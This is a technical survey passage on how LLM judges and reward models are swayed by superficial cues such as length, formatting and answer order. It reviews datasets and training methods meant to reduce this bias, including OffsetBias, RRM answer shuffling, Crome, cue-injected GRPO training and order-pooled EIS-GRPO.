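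With more labels, a developer can use them to fit the correction itself. Xu and colleagues did this on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels that includes pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the human labels, raised agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

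### Judges that learn from labels

The non-identifiability result concerns inferring the causes of a judge's verdicts from the verdicts themselves, which is a different problem from training a judge. A trained judge uses the same parameters for every answer, so it can't set each answer's quality independently. It also learns from labels, and if those labels reflect quality alone, every pair in which the better answer lacks the cue is direct evidence against following the cue.

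The training data must contain enough of these pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this requirement latent positivity, meaning that every combination of the relevant features has to occur. They trained reward models on answers with known scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, using labels that depended on both. They then tested the models on answers where a high score on one feature tended to come with a low score on the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features had been uncorrelated in training, and 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9. On new data that resembled the training set, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop. Both features are part of quality here, but a cue that usually accompanies good answers creates the same difficulty. More data can reduce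 this difficulty as long as some exceptions exist.

More data can't help if the labellers themselves follow the cue. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of the non-identifiability result for this case. They model each labeller's choice as depending on the answer's real reward plus that labeller's personal liking for the cue. If the reward of every answer with the cue rises by one point and every labeller's liking for the cue falls by one point, the probability of every vote stays the same. The proof allows any reward function, so shared parameters don't solve the problem if the judge can recognise the cue in the text, as a language model easily can with length or formatting.

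If one labeller favours long answers more than another does, their votes will show the difference, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It shows that, under certain conditions, a varied group of labellers makes it possible to recover the factors they all care about, but those factors would include any cue that sways all of them.

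Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 labellers, most of whom favoured women's names. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate judge, raised the share of women's names in a small model's signatures from 50% to 96%. Adding a parameter for the labellers' bias reduced the share to about 55%. That result depended on more than the votes, because the method tends to keep the cue as common as it was in the starting model. In this case, an even split was plainly a reasonable target.

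Length has no such target. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won about 73% of the time. The same method removed about half of the length that ordinary training added. Ferrara and colleagues say token counts can't show whether that was the right amount to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. They suggest using a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased, which is again the trusted-anchor remedy.

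People who can judge quality without being swayed by superficial cues may be hard to find. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators prefer more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness distorts their judgment of errors. Experts may be swayed too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents. They caution that this need not be bias, since careful legal work often takes more words.

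Comparing a judge with people measures only the bias that it doesn't share with them. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the version with markdown formatting in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs. Four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, a gap that is hard to justify by readability. GPT-4o's rate was close to the annotators', which could mean that it rewards formatting only where it helps the reader, or that it shares their bias toward formatting. The sample is also very small, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

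### Counterfactual invariance

The goal of all this has had a formal name for some years. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

**f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))** for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. For example, a judge that is invariant to confident wording gives an answer the same score whether it begins with "certainly" or "I think".

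Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant predictor must produce. In some datasets, its scores must have the same distribution with and without the feature. In others, the distributions must match within each label, for instance among the good answers and among the bad ones. Which pattern applies depends on how the text, the label and the feature came to be related. In one test on product reviews, enforcing the wrong pattern made a classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Even the right pattern is only a necessary condition, so a predictor can satisfy it and still react to the feature.

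Invariance can also reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues describe enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Because enthusiasm causes the added detail, a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail, even though it is useful. Likewise, a judge that is invariant to length would have to ignore any information that an answer contains only because it is longer.

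With paired versions, a developer can train for invariance directly instead of relying on these indirect patterns. Injecting cues into existing answers is a practical way for bias-aware training to create these pairs.

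## Building training data that contains the cues

Ordinary preference data often contain too few pairs in which the better answer lacks the superficial cue, so developers make these pairs themselves. To do so, they need a worse answer that looks better and a way to make sure it really is worse.

### Worse answers that look good

An answer to a different question is the cheapest source. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), took such answers from a dataset they already had. Several of them later built JudgeBiasBench. For each instruction I, a program searched the dataset for the most similar other instruction I′ whose similarity stayed below a fixed limit ε:

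**I′ = the instruction that maximises sim(I, I′), subject to sim(I, I′) < ε**

The answer to the original instruction I became the chosen answer and the answer to the related instruction I′ became the rejected one, so no new labeling was needed. The rejected answer reads well and covers a related subject, but it doesn't do what the user asked. The limit on how similar I and I′ can be matters because the same answer might be correct for two nearly identical instructions.

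The researchers added these pairs to the training data of a judge based on Vicuna-7B and tested it on LLMBar, which has one set of ordinary pairs and four sets with attractive wrong answers. On GPTInst, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction, accuracy rose from 24% to 64%. It reached 73% when they also drew rejected answers from those most similar to the correct answer. On GPTOut, whose misleading answers GPT-4 wrote, accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, and then to 39% when they added the similar rejected answers. The judge had learned to notice one kind of wrong answer, but this didn't help it notice every other kind. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 71.5% to 69%.

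This search doesn't guarantee that the rejected answer looks better than the chosen one. The researchers tried to ensure it by rating answers with a classifier that didn't see the instruction, then picking the neighbours with the highest ratings. Average accuracy across the five sets dropped from 55% to 47%. They conclude that superficial quality can't be judged from the answer alone. Another possible reason for the drop is that choosing by rating gives less weight to similarity, which makes the rejected answers easier to spot.

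Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had strong models write the rejected answers instead. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but found it hard to get answers of the right difficulty. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, and the attractive style came by itself. They used two methods:

- **Off-topic answers:** GPT-4 changed the instruction slightly and answered the changed version. The chosen answer was a response to the original instruction, either from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, or from the source dataset. The rejected answer was therefore often the more polished of the two.
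- **Erroneous answers:** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction but made one of five mistakes: a false fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing point, or a slight departure from the task. The example in one of the prompts is a fluent description of the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea.

GPT-4 then checked that the changed instruction was different, or that the erroneous answer was wrong. Two fairly weak judges also tried every pair, and the researchers removed the pairs that both got right. Together, these filters removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

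Adding these pairs to 268,000 existing training examples raised the accuracy of a judge based on Llama-3-8B from 63.7% to 76.3% on LLMBar's four misleading sets. Its accuracy also rose from 66.3% to 85.0% on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 examples that Park and colleagues selected or wrote by hand to test six biases. Leaving out the off-topic pairs lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 14 points but barely changed it on two more general benchmarks. Leaving out the erroneous pairs lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three. So the off-topic pairs mostly helped with tests built the same way, while the erroneous pairs helped more broadly.

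GPT-4's style is itself a cue in the OffsetBias data. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers, whereas in most older datasets it wrote the preferred ones. A judge could therefore do well on the OffsetBias pairs by marking down GPT-4's style without finding the errors. Park and colleagues say that their results could come from judges learning to do either. They also acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

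### Shuffling answers between prompts

Both datasets require someone to decide in advance what a misleading answer looks like. Robust reward model training (RRM) requires neither that decision nor new answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a preference label can depend on a contextual signal S and an artifact A. S is how well each answer meets the needs of its prompt. A is anything about the answers that is visible without the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If S and A always rise together, nobody can tell from the labels which one matters.

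Their solution is to keep the answers and change the prompt. A good answer to one question is useless for another, but its length and formatting stay the same. For each prompt, the method takes the prompt's own two answers and adds the two answers from each of two other prompts, drawn at random. These six answers form 15 pairs under the original prompt:

- The prompt's own two answers keep their original label (1 pair).
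- An own answer beats a foreign one, even if it was originally the rejected answer (8 pairs).
- Two foreign answers are a tie (6 pairs).

Suppose bold type appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. In the eight pairs that match an own answer with a foreign one, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally chosen, and the rest were originally rejected. Winners and losers therefore both have bold type 50% of the time, so bold type no longer predicts which answer wins. The same holds for any artifact, including ones nobody has noticed.

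The original pairs remain in the data, so the correlation gets weaker but doesn't disappear. Most of the 14 new pairs per prompt are too easy to teach much. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary judge on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. In the expanded set, the lengths were close to balanced, and the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average. The filter probably contributed to this change, since an ordinary judge often gets a pair wrong because a cue misleads it.

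With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from trick questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. When RRM chose the training pairs for another model, that model's win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length, was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% when an ordinary judge chose them, and its answers were 29% shorter. The ties seem to matter less than the other new pairs, since the win rate was still 51.7% without the ties. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) later also found the shuffling effective.

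Liu and colleagues tested a cue they controlled by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the same prefix to some of a model's answers at random and had an ordinary judge and a judge trained with RRM each pick the best of 8 or 64. The judge trained with RRM picked answers with the prefix less often.

The answers that RRM takes from other conversations are off-topic, so the new pairs teach a judge to check relevance but not to find a subtle mistake in a relevant answer. This may partly explain why accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, though Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts affect mathematics and code less. RRM also can't balance a cue that depends on the prompt. Whether an answer agrees with the user, for example, depends on what that user said, and an answer from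 another conversation rarely agrees or disagrees with it.

### Writing answers around a chosen cue

The dataset that Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026 covers cues of this kind by naming them. It uses the same twelve cues as JudgeBiasBench, and combines OffsetBias's deliberate errors with the requests for particular biases that Park's team had abandoned. The process has four steps:

1. **Sample ordinary pairs.** These come from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K, a preference dataset covering many kinds of task.
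2. **Pick cues at random** for each pair.
3. **Add each cue.** For the seven superficial cues and the two identity cues, GPT-4o reads the instruction and writes a new rejected answer. It should be plausible and well written, contain a subtle error of fact or meaning, and display the cue prominently. The instruction and the chosen answer don't change. For a claimed majority, a pause for thought or position, the researchers edit the prompt as they did for JudgeBiasBench.
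4. **Verify the order.** GPT-4o compares the chosen answer with the new rejected ones, and the researchers discard any case in which the chosen answer is no longer better. This removed 11.9% of what they had generated.

The result is an instruction with one chosen answer, its original rejected answer, and one or more rejected answers that carry cues.

In one example that passed the check, the user asks "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The chosen answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The new rejected answer, written to sound confident, gives the result as "undoubtedly" 666, a number "universally recognized" for its eerie associations. GPT-4o kept the pair because 666 is wrong, although a user who wanted a joke might prefer the 666 answer. The neatly formatted guide to debating, written for the user who wanted an argument, failed the check.

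These are new answers that contain both the cue and an error, unlike the light rewrites in JudgeBiasBench. A judge can therefore get the pair right by finding the error or simply by rejecting the cue, and it receives the same reward either way. The two datasets also differ in where they put statements of gender or race, which Zhou and colleagues describe adding to the worse answer in training and to the better one in the benchmark.

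Training data that targets specific cues helps a judge much more than general data when the test uses the same cues. Zhou and colleagues trained discriminative judges based on Qwen2.5-7B with the hinge loss on three sets of data. Ordinary pairs alone gave a BSR of 33.3%. Adding OffsetBias lowered it to 29.6%, and adding the cue-specific answers instead lowered it to 14.4%. The comparison favours the cue-specific data, because OffsetBias wasn't designed to cover all of these cues. It also doesn't show which dataset would better protect a judge against a cue that neither contains.

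### Checking the new pairs

If GPT-4o accidentally writes a better answer than the chosen one, training on the pair will push the judge to reject good work. GPT-4o also does the verification that is supposed to catch these cases, and it may favour its own writing. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the check with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from a different developer. The two verifiers agreed on 83.7% of the cases, and the researchers conclude that the choice of verifier has little practical effect.

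The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o accepted 88.1% of the cases. If the comparison covered every case GPT-4o checked, a second verifier that accepted them all without reading them would have agreed with it 88.1% of the time, more often than Qwen did. The numbers also imply that Qwen rejected at least 4.4% of all cases after GPT-4o had accepted them, but they don't show which model was right.

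A check by people is more informative. The two PhD students who checked the benchmark also examined 100 of the new answers that had passed verification, spread over the seven superficial cues. They found that the original order of quality still held in 96% of them, so the true share is probably between 90% and 98%. The students agreed on 97% of the cases before discussing the rest.

Only 87% of the sampled answers contained the intended cue. All 14 answers for formatting and all 14 for sycophancy had it, but only 12 of 15 for length, 12 of 15 for citations and 10 of 14 for concreteness. An answer without its intended cue is still wrong, so it probably does little harm as a rejected answer, though the judge gets less practice against that cue than the developer planned. The students didn't check the identity cues. They also saw none of the discarded cases, so nobody knows how many sound pairs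 the filter threw away.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether verification helps by training a discriminative judge based on Qwen2.5-7B on the unfiltered data. It did worse than with verified data on JudgeBiasBench and on three of the four general benchmarks, with the largest drop on RewardBench. It scored 70.3% instead of 71.6% on RMB, and 70.4% instead of 71.3% on RM-Bench. It scored slightly higher on JudgeBench, by about three pairs out of 350. Verification therefore helps, although the mislabelled pairs had fairly little effect on the last three benchmarks.

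### Changing the quality and leaving the cues unnamed

A developer who lists the cues will miss some. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) list the elements of quality instead, because they believe there are far fewer of them. Their method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The same model then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. To lower accuracy, for instance, it might replace a correct fact with a false one. The original and rewritten answers form a new preference pair, with the better version labeled "chosen".

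These pairs show the judge what quality is, but they can still contain cues. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the judge could learn to reward the length. Crome therefore takes the same two answers, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. It does this with the original preference pairs too. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in length or style should earn nothing. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

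**loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]**

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by two points. The total loss is the sum of this tie loss and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the preference pairs.

The original data contain about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and rewriting produces about ten times as many. Srivastava and colleagues then keep only the pairs that an ordinary judge ranks incorrectly or with low confidence, a filter similar to the one in RRM. The final set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

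They compared an ordinary judge, RRM and Crome on three tests: unseen pairs from UltraFeedback, RewardBench, and reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant text to RewardBench's pairs. They had to rebuild reWordBench from its description because its creators had not released it. The table shows accuracy for judges based on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together.

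| Training | UltraFeedback (%) | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome showed no benefit on UltraFeedback, but it led RRM by 8 points on the altered pairs, although its training data was not designed to include these alterations. Much of its gain over RRM on RewardBench came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. For judges that score each answer separately, the advantage on RewardBench was smaller (85.5% against 83.5%), and RRM remained better on trick questions.

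Part of Crome's lead over RRM may come from the model that writes its answers. RRM only rearranges existing text, whereas Crome's training data also carries some of Gemini's information about what makes an answer good. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It still beat RRM, but by much less. The list of quality attributes also comes from a language model, so if the list wrongly includes a superficial cue, the training data will reward that cue.

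The ties also leave a loophole, because a judge could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but still reward it when they are relevant. On reWordBench, all the versions with ties did better than one with only the rewritten preference pairs, which suggests that what the judge learns from off-topic answers transfers at least partly to relevant ones. An alternative is to make ties from relevant answers by rewriting the worse answer until its content matches the better one. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Rewriting avoids the loophole, but matching the content exactly is hard, and a pair that still differs in quality is wrongly labeled a tie.

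### Where each design puts the cue

The datasets differ most in which answers carry the cue and how pairs are labelled. The second row also includes *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, by Wang and colleagues, which trains a judge on cues that appear equally often with right and wrong options.

| Design | Used by | What the labels teach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only on the worse answer | Park and colleagues; most cues in Zhou and colleagues (2026) | An answer with the cue can be worse | The judge may hold the cue against good answers |
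| Cue equally often on both sides | Liu and colleagues, in pairs of an own and a foreign answer; Wang and colleagues | The cue doesn't predict which answer is better | The original pairs may still favour the cue if they stay in the data |
| Cue difference labelled a tie | Liu and colleagues; Srivastava and colleagues | The cue is worth no points by itself | The lesson may apply only to off-topic answers, or rewriting may change the quality |

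## Reinforcement learning for judges that write their verdicts

Zhou and colleagues train generative judges in two stages on their pairs that contain superficial cues. They first train the judge to imitate a small set of judgments written by GPT-4o. They then train it on many pairs with GRPO, rewarding it for picking the better answer.

### A supervised start

For each of the twelve cues, the researchers sampled 100 training examples and had GPT-4o reason through them in writing, which makes 1,200 examples in all. They then fine-tuned the judge to reproduce these texts. If x is the judging prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of GPT-4o's judgment, the loss is

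**loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)**

where the sum runs over all the words and p is the probability that the judge gives to each one. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Most of these words are phrasing and layout, so the judge can lower the loss a lot without getting better at choosing. That matters less in a first stage, which mainly teaches the judge to write out its reasoning in a format a program can read.

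### The GRPO objective

In the second stage, the judge writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and training adjusts it to maximise

**J = E[ (1/G) Σ min(ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D(π, π_ref) ]**

The symbols mean the following:

- **G** is the number of outputs in the group, and the sum runs over them. Zhou and colleagues use four.
- **π** is the judge in its current state, and **π_old** is the judge as it was when it wrote the group.
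- **ρᵢ** = π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) shows how much more probable output yᵢ, meaning the reasoning and the verdict together, has become since then.
- **Aᵢ** is the advantage: the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- **clip** keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.
- **D** is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the judge's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, **π_ref**. The reference is usually the judge at the start of this stage, and **β** sets how much the distance counts.
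- **E** is the average over the prompts in the training data and the outputs that the judge writes for them.

The clipping limits how much any one output can increase the objective. If ε = 0.2 and an output has an advantage of 1, its term in the sum reaches 1.2 when its probability rises by 20%, and stays at 1.2 if the probability rises further. For an output with an advantage of −1, the term stops increasing once the probability has fallen by 20%. But if that output becomes more probable, the minimum selects the unclipped value and the penalty keeps growing.

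The reward r is again 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for a broken format. It contains no term for bias, and a developer could use it unchanged to train a judge on ordinary pairs, so only the pairs and GPT-4o's example judgments can make this training bias-aware.

### One group worked through

Suppose the judge writes four outputs comparing two answers to the question "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4, and the one with superficial cues confidently gives 666. Two outputs pick the answer 4. The third praises the confident wording and picks 666. The fourth picks 666 and also breaks the format. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.65.

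| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 4 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.96 |
| Picks 4 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.96 |
| Picks 666 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.58 |
| Picks 666, wrong format | −0.5 | −0.875 | −1.35 |

Training raises the probability of every word in the first two outputs and lowers it for every word in the other two, most strongly for the fourth. If one of the first two outputs picked 4 only because the other answer sounded too confident, training makes that argument more probable too.

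The size of the format penalty matters less than it seems, because the advantage depends on how the rewards in a group compare. If all four verdicts in a group are right but one is badly formatted, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The badly formatted verdict then has an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong verdict among three right ones.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and only the divergence term remains, which keeps the judge close to the reference copy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes measuring the share of groups with identical rewards. Its groups contain answers that a judge has scored, but the arithmetic is the same. In its example, six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0. More than half of the pairs are ties, but the group still provides a learning signal because the rewards are not all equal.

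Answers with superficial cues help here by making the judge's verdicts disagree more often. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a pair, and its outputs are independent and well formatted, all four outputs in a group will agree about 66% of the time, and the judge will learn nothing from those groups. If a cue lowers its success rate to 60%, all four will agree only about 16% of the time, so the judge will learn from about 84% of groups instead of 34%.

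### What lowered the bias

Zhou and colleagues tested each part of the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the results on JudgeBiasBench. The last row gives the results for a judge trained on ordinary pairs plus Park and colleagues' OffsetBias data.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Injected accuracy (%) | BSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised start only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
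| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| Both stages, no cue-bearing data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Both stages, with cue-bearing data | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| OffsetBias, supervised learning | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |

Imitating GPT-4o's judgments by itself had almost no effect on bias, even though the examples covered every cue in the test. GRPO more than halved the BSR, with or without the supervised start. The fourth row helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, since training with the same two stages on ordinary pairs lowered the BSR by about 6 points. Adding the cues lowered it by another 10.

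Some of those first 6 points may reflect steadier verdicts rather than less bias, because inconsistency alone raises the BSR and training a judge to favour one verdict on each pair could make it more consistent. The fully trained judge is also more accurate with the cues than without them, so it may have learned to penalise answers for some cues.

The choice of teacher for the supervised start seemed to matter. After the same GRPO stage, the BSR was 10.8% with reasoning from GPT-4o, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 14.3% when the judge first learned to give verdicts without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning helps, but the judge that skipped the supervised start had a BSR of 12.7%, which is better than with Gemini as the teacher.

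Removing the format penalty raised the BSR from 10.8% to 13.6%. The researchers say this is because, without the penalty, GRPO tends to skip the intermediate reasoning and reward the final choice more directly.

Differences of this size may be partly chance. The main experiment used one cue-bearing pair for every four ordinary ones, and the BSR was 10.8%. At ratios of 2:4, 3:4 and 4:4, it was 15.1%, 11.1% and 11.9%. There's no obvious reason why 2:4 should be worse than the ratios on either side, so repeating a training run might well shift the result by a few points.

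The main finding, that training on cue-bearing data lowers BSR, is better supported. Across all these variations, nine judges trained with GRPO on such data had BSRs between 10.8% and 15.1%, compared with 20.7% for the judge trained without it. The headline figure of 10.8% is the lowest of the nine, so a repeat would probably give a somewhat higher figure.

The comparison with OffsetBias is harder to interpret because the judges differ in both training data and training procedure. The OffsetBias judge learned by supervised fine-tuning, whereas the bias-aware judge also had GRPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of the gap. A fair test would use GRPO on both datasets. They did train discriminative judges on each dataset with the same loss, and the cue-specific data led to a much lower BSR. The data therefore probably explains much of the gap here too, but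 these results don't show how much.

The researchers report only the overall BSR for the trained judges. A third of the benchmark's pairs test position, a claimed majority or a pause for thought, none of which involves rewriting an answer. A large improvement on those pairs could hide a small one on length or formatting. In another test, with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger generative judges had noticeably lower BSRs after the same training.

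### Pooling both orders of a pair

Position differs from the other cues because a program can change it without changing the quality of either answer. A judge that picks a different answer after the two are swapped must be wrong once. No model has to rewrite the answers, and nobody has to check that their quality stayed the same. Developers can therefore build consistency into the training algorithm or the reward.

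Reinforcement learning on its own doesn't reliably remove order bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several existing reasoning judges trained this way. Changing the order of the answers shifted the accuracy of two versions of RM-R1-7B by 9.9 and 11.9 points on the InfoBench test. For RRM-7B, a "reward reasoning model" unrelated to the RRM method of shuffling answers, the shift reached 46.2 points on a test of instruction following.

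For example, ordinary GRPO can't correct a judge that always picks the first answer. All the outputs in a group are generated with the answers in the same order, so the judge's verdicts are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether the better answer comes first. The rewards are therefore equal and the advantages are zero. Training on both orders doesn't help if each order forms its own group.

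Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, put both orders into one group. They call the method Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), because the two prompts are equivalent starting points for the same judgment. The judge writes 16 outputs for each order, and the advantage of each output is the sum of two parts:

**A = (r − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (r − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)**

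For the judge that always picks the first answer, half of the 32 rewards are now 1 and half are 0, ignoring the format reward. The first part of the advantage is +1 for the right verdicts and −1 for the wrong ones, so the judge can now learn from them.

Most judges have a weaker preference. Suppose a judge writes four outputs for each order. It is right all four times when the better answer comes first, but only once when it comes second. The table compares the advantages.

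| Output | Separate groups | EIS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, better answer first | 0 | +0.77 |
| Right, better answer second | +1.73 | +2.51 |
| Wrong, better answer second | −0.58 | −1.87 |

EIS-GRPO most strongly reinforces the one correct verdict that went against the judge's preference. It also discourages the verdicts that followed the preference about three times as strongly as ordinary GRPO does.

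The researchers tested this on CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, with about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and reading questions. They used JudgeBench and their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. In the table, "right" means the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and "consistent" means it picks the same answer in both orders, whether or not that answer is the better one.

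| Training | JudgeBench right (%) | JudgeBench consistent (%) | ReasoningJudgeBench right (%) | ReasoningJudgeBench consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders in separate groups | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| First part of the advantage only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

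EIS-GRPO did best on every measure, although training on both orders in separate groups took twice as long. The judge trained with only the first part of the advantage, which compares outputs across orders, hardly improved. Supervised fine-tuning on judgments by Llama-3.1-70B lowered the original judge's JudgeBench score from 49.1% to 42.9%.

The benefit depended on group size. With 16 or 24 outputs instead of 32, the score on ReasoningJudgeBench was about 41%, no better than ordinary GRPO with 32. Doubling the group to 64 brought no further gain. Zhou and colleagues use groups of four, so their judges might need much larger groups to benefit.

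A more consistent judge isn't always more accurate. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the number on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses fell from 109 to 66. The number it got right in both orders rose from 172 to 199, but the number it got wrong in both orders also rose, from 69 to 85. So more than a third of the improvement in consistency came from consistently wrong verdicts.

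### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Another approach is to change the reward. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs and processed both orders of each pair together. In one version, the judge received a reward of 1 only if it was right in both orders, so a correct verdict that depended on position earned nothing.

They compared this with two simpler versions that rewarded each correct verdict separately. One was trained on each pair in a single random order, and the other on both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which reads one answer at a time and writes a score from 0 to 10. It learned from the same pairs, receiving a reward of 1 if it gave the better answer the higher score. All the judges in the table are based on Llama-3.1-8B. PPE Correctness is a set of 12,700 pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers.

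| Judge | PPE Correctness: right in both orders (%) | PPE Correctness: changed or tied (%) | JudgeBench: right in both orders (%) | JudgeBench: changed or tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compares answers | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Trained on one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
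| Trained pointwise judge | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On PPE Correctness, the consistency reward clearly reduced the number of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped, but it didn't make the judge more accurate in a single attempt. Average accuracy over the two orders was 58.3% with the reward and 58.8% without it. With the reward, the judge was right in both orders on more pairs.

The result on JudgeBench is less clear. Without the consistency reward, the judge was right 63% of the time in one order and 51% in the other. With it, the figures were 52% and 65%, so the judge's preference for one position reversed but did not shrink.

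The gain of about three points on JudgeBench could also be chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, the score rose by a similar amount, from 42.0% to 44.9%. But if GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so the two runs should have differed only by chance unless the researchers treated unreadable outputs as a third case. They preferred the simplest reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise. A format reward didn't help either, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, though this comparison measured general accuracy, not sensitivity to cues.

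The pointwise judge does far better in the table, partly because order can't affect its scores, so it has to rank each pair correctly only once, while the other judges have to do so twice. If its ties were broken at random, it would be right on about 58.5% of the PPE pairs, almost the same as a comparing judge that sees each pair once. The pointwise judge is therefore more convenient when order matters, but no better at recognising the right answer on this test. At 70 billion parameters, its lead over a comparing judge trained on both orders shrank to about four points on PPE and disappeared on JudgeBench.

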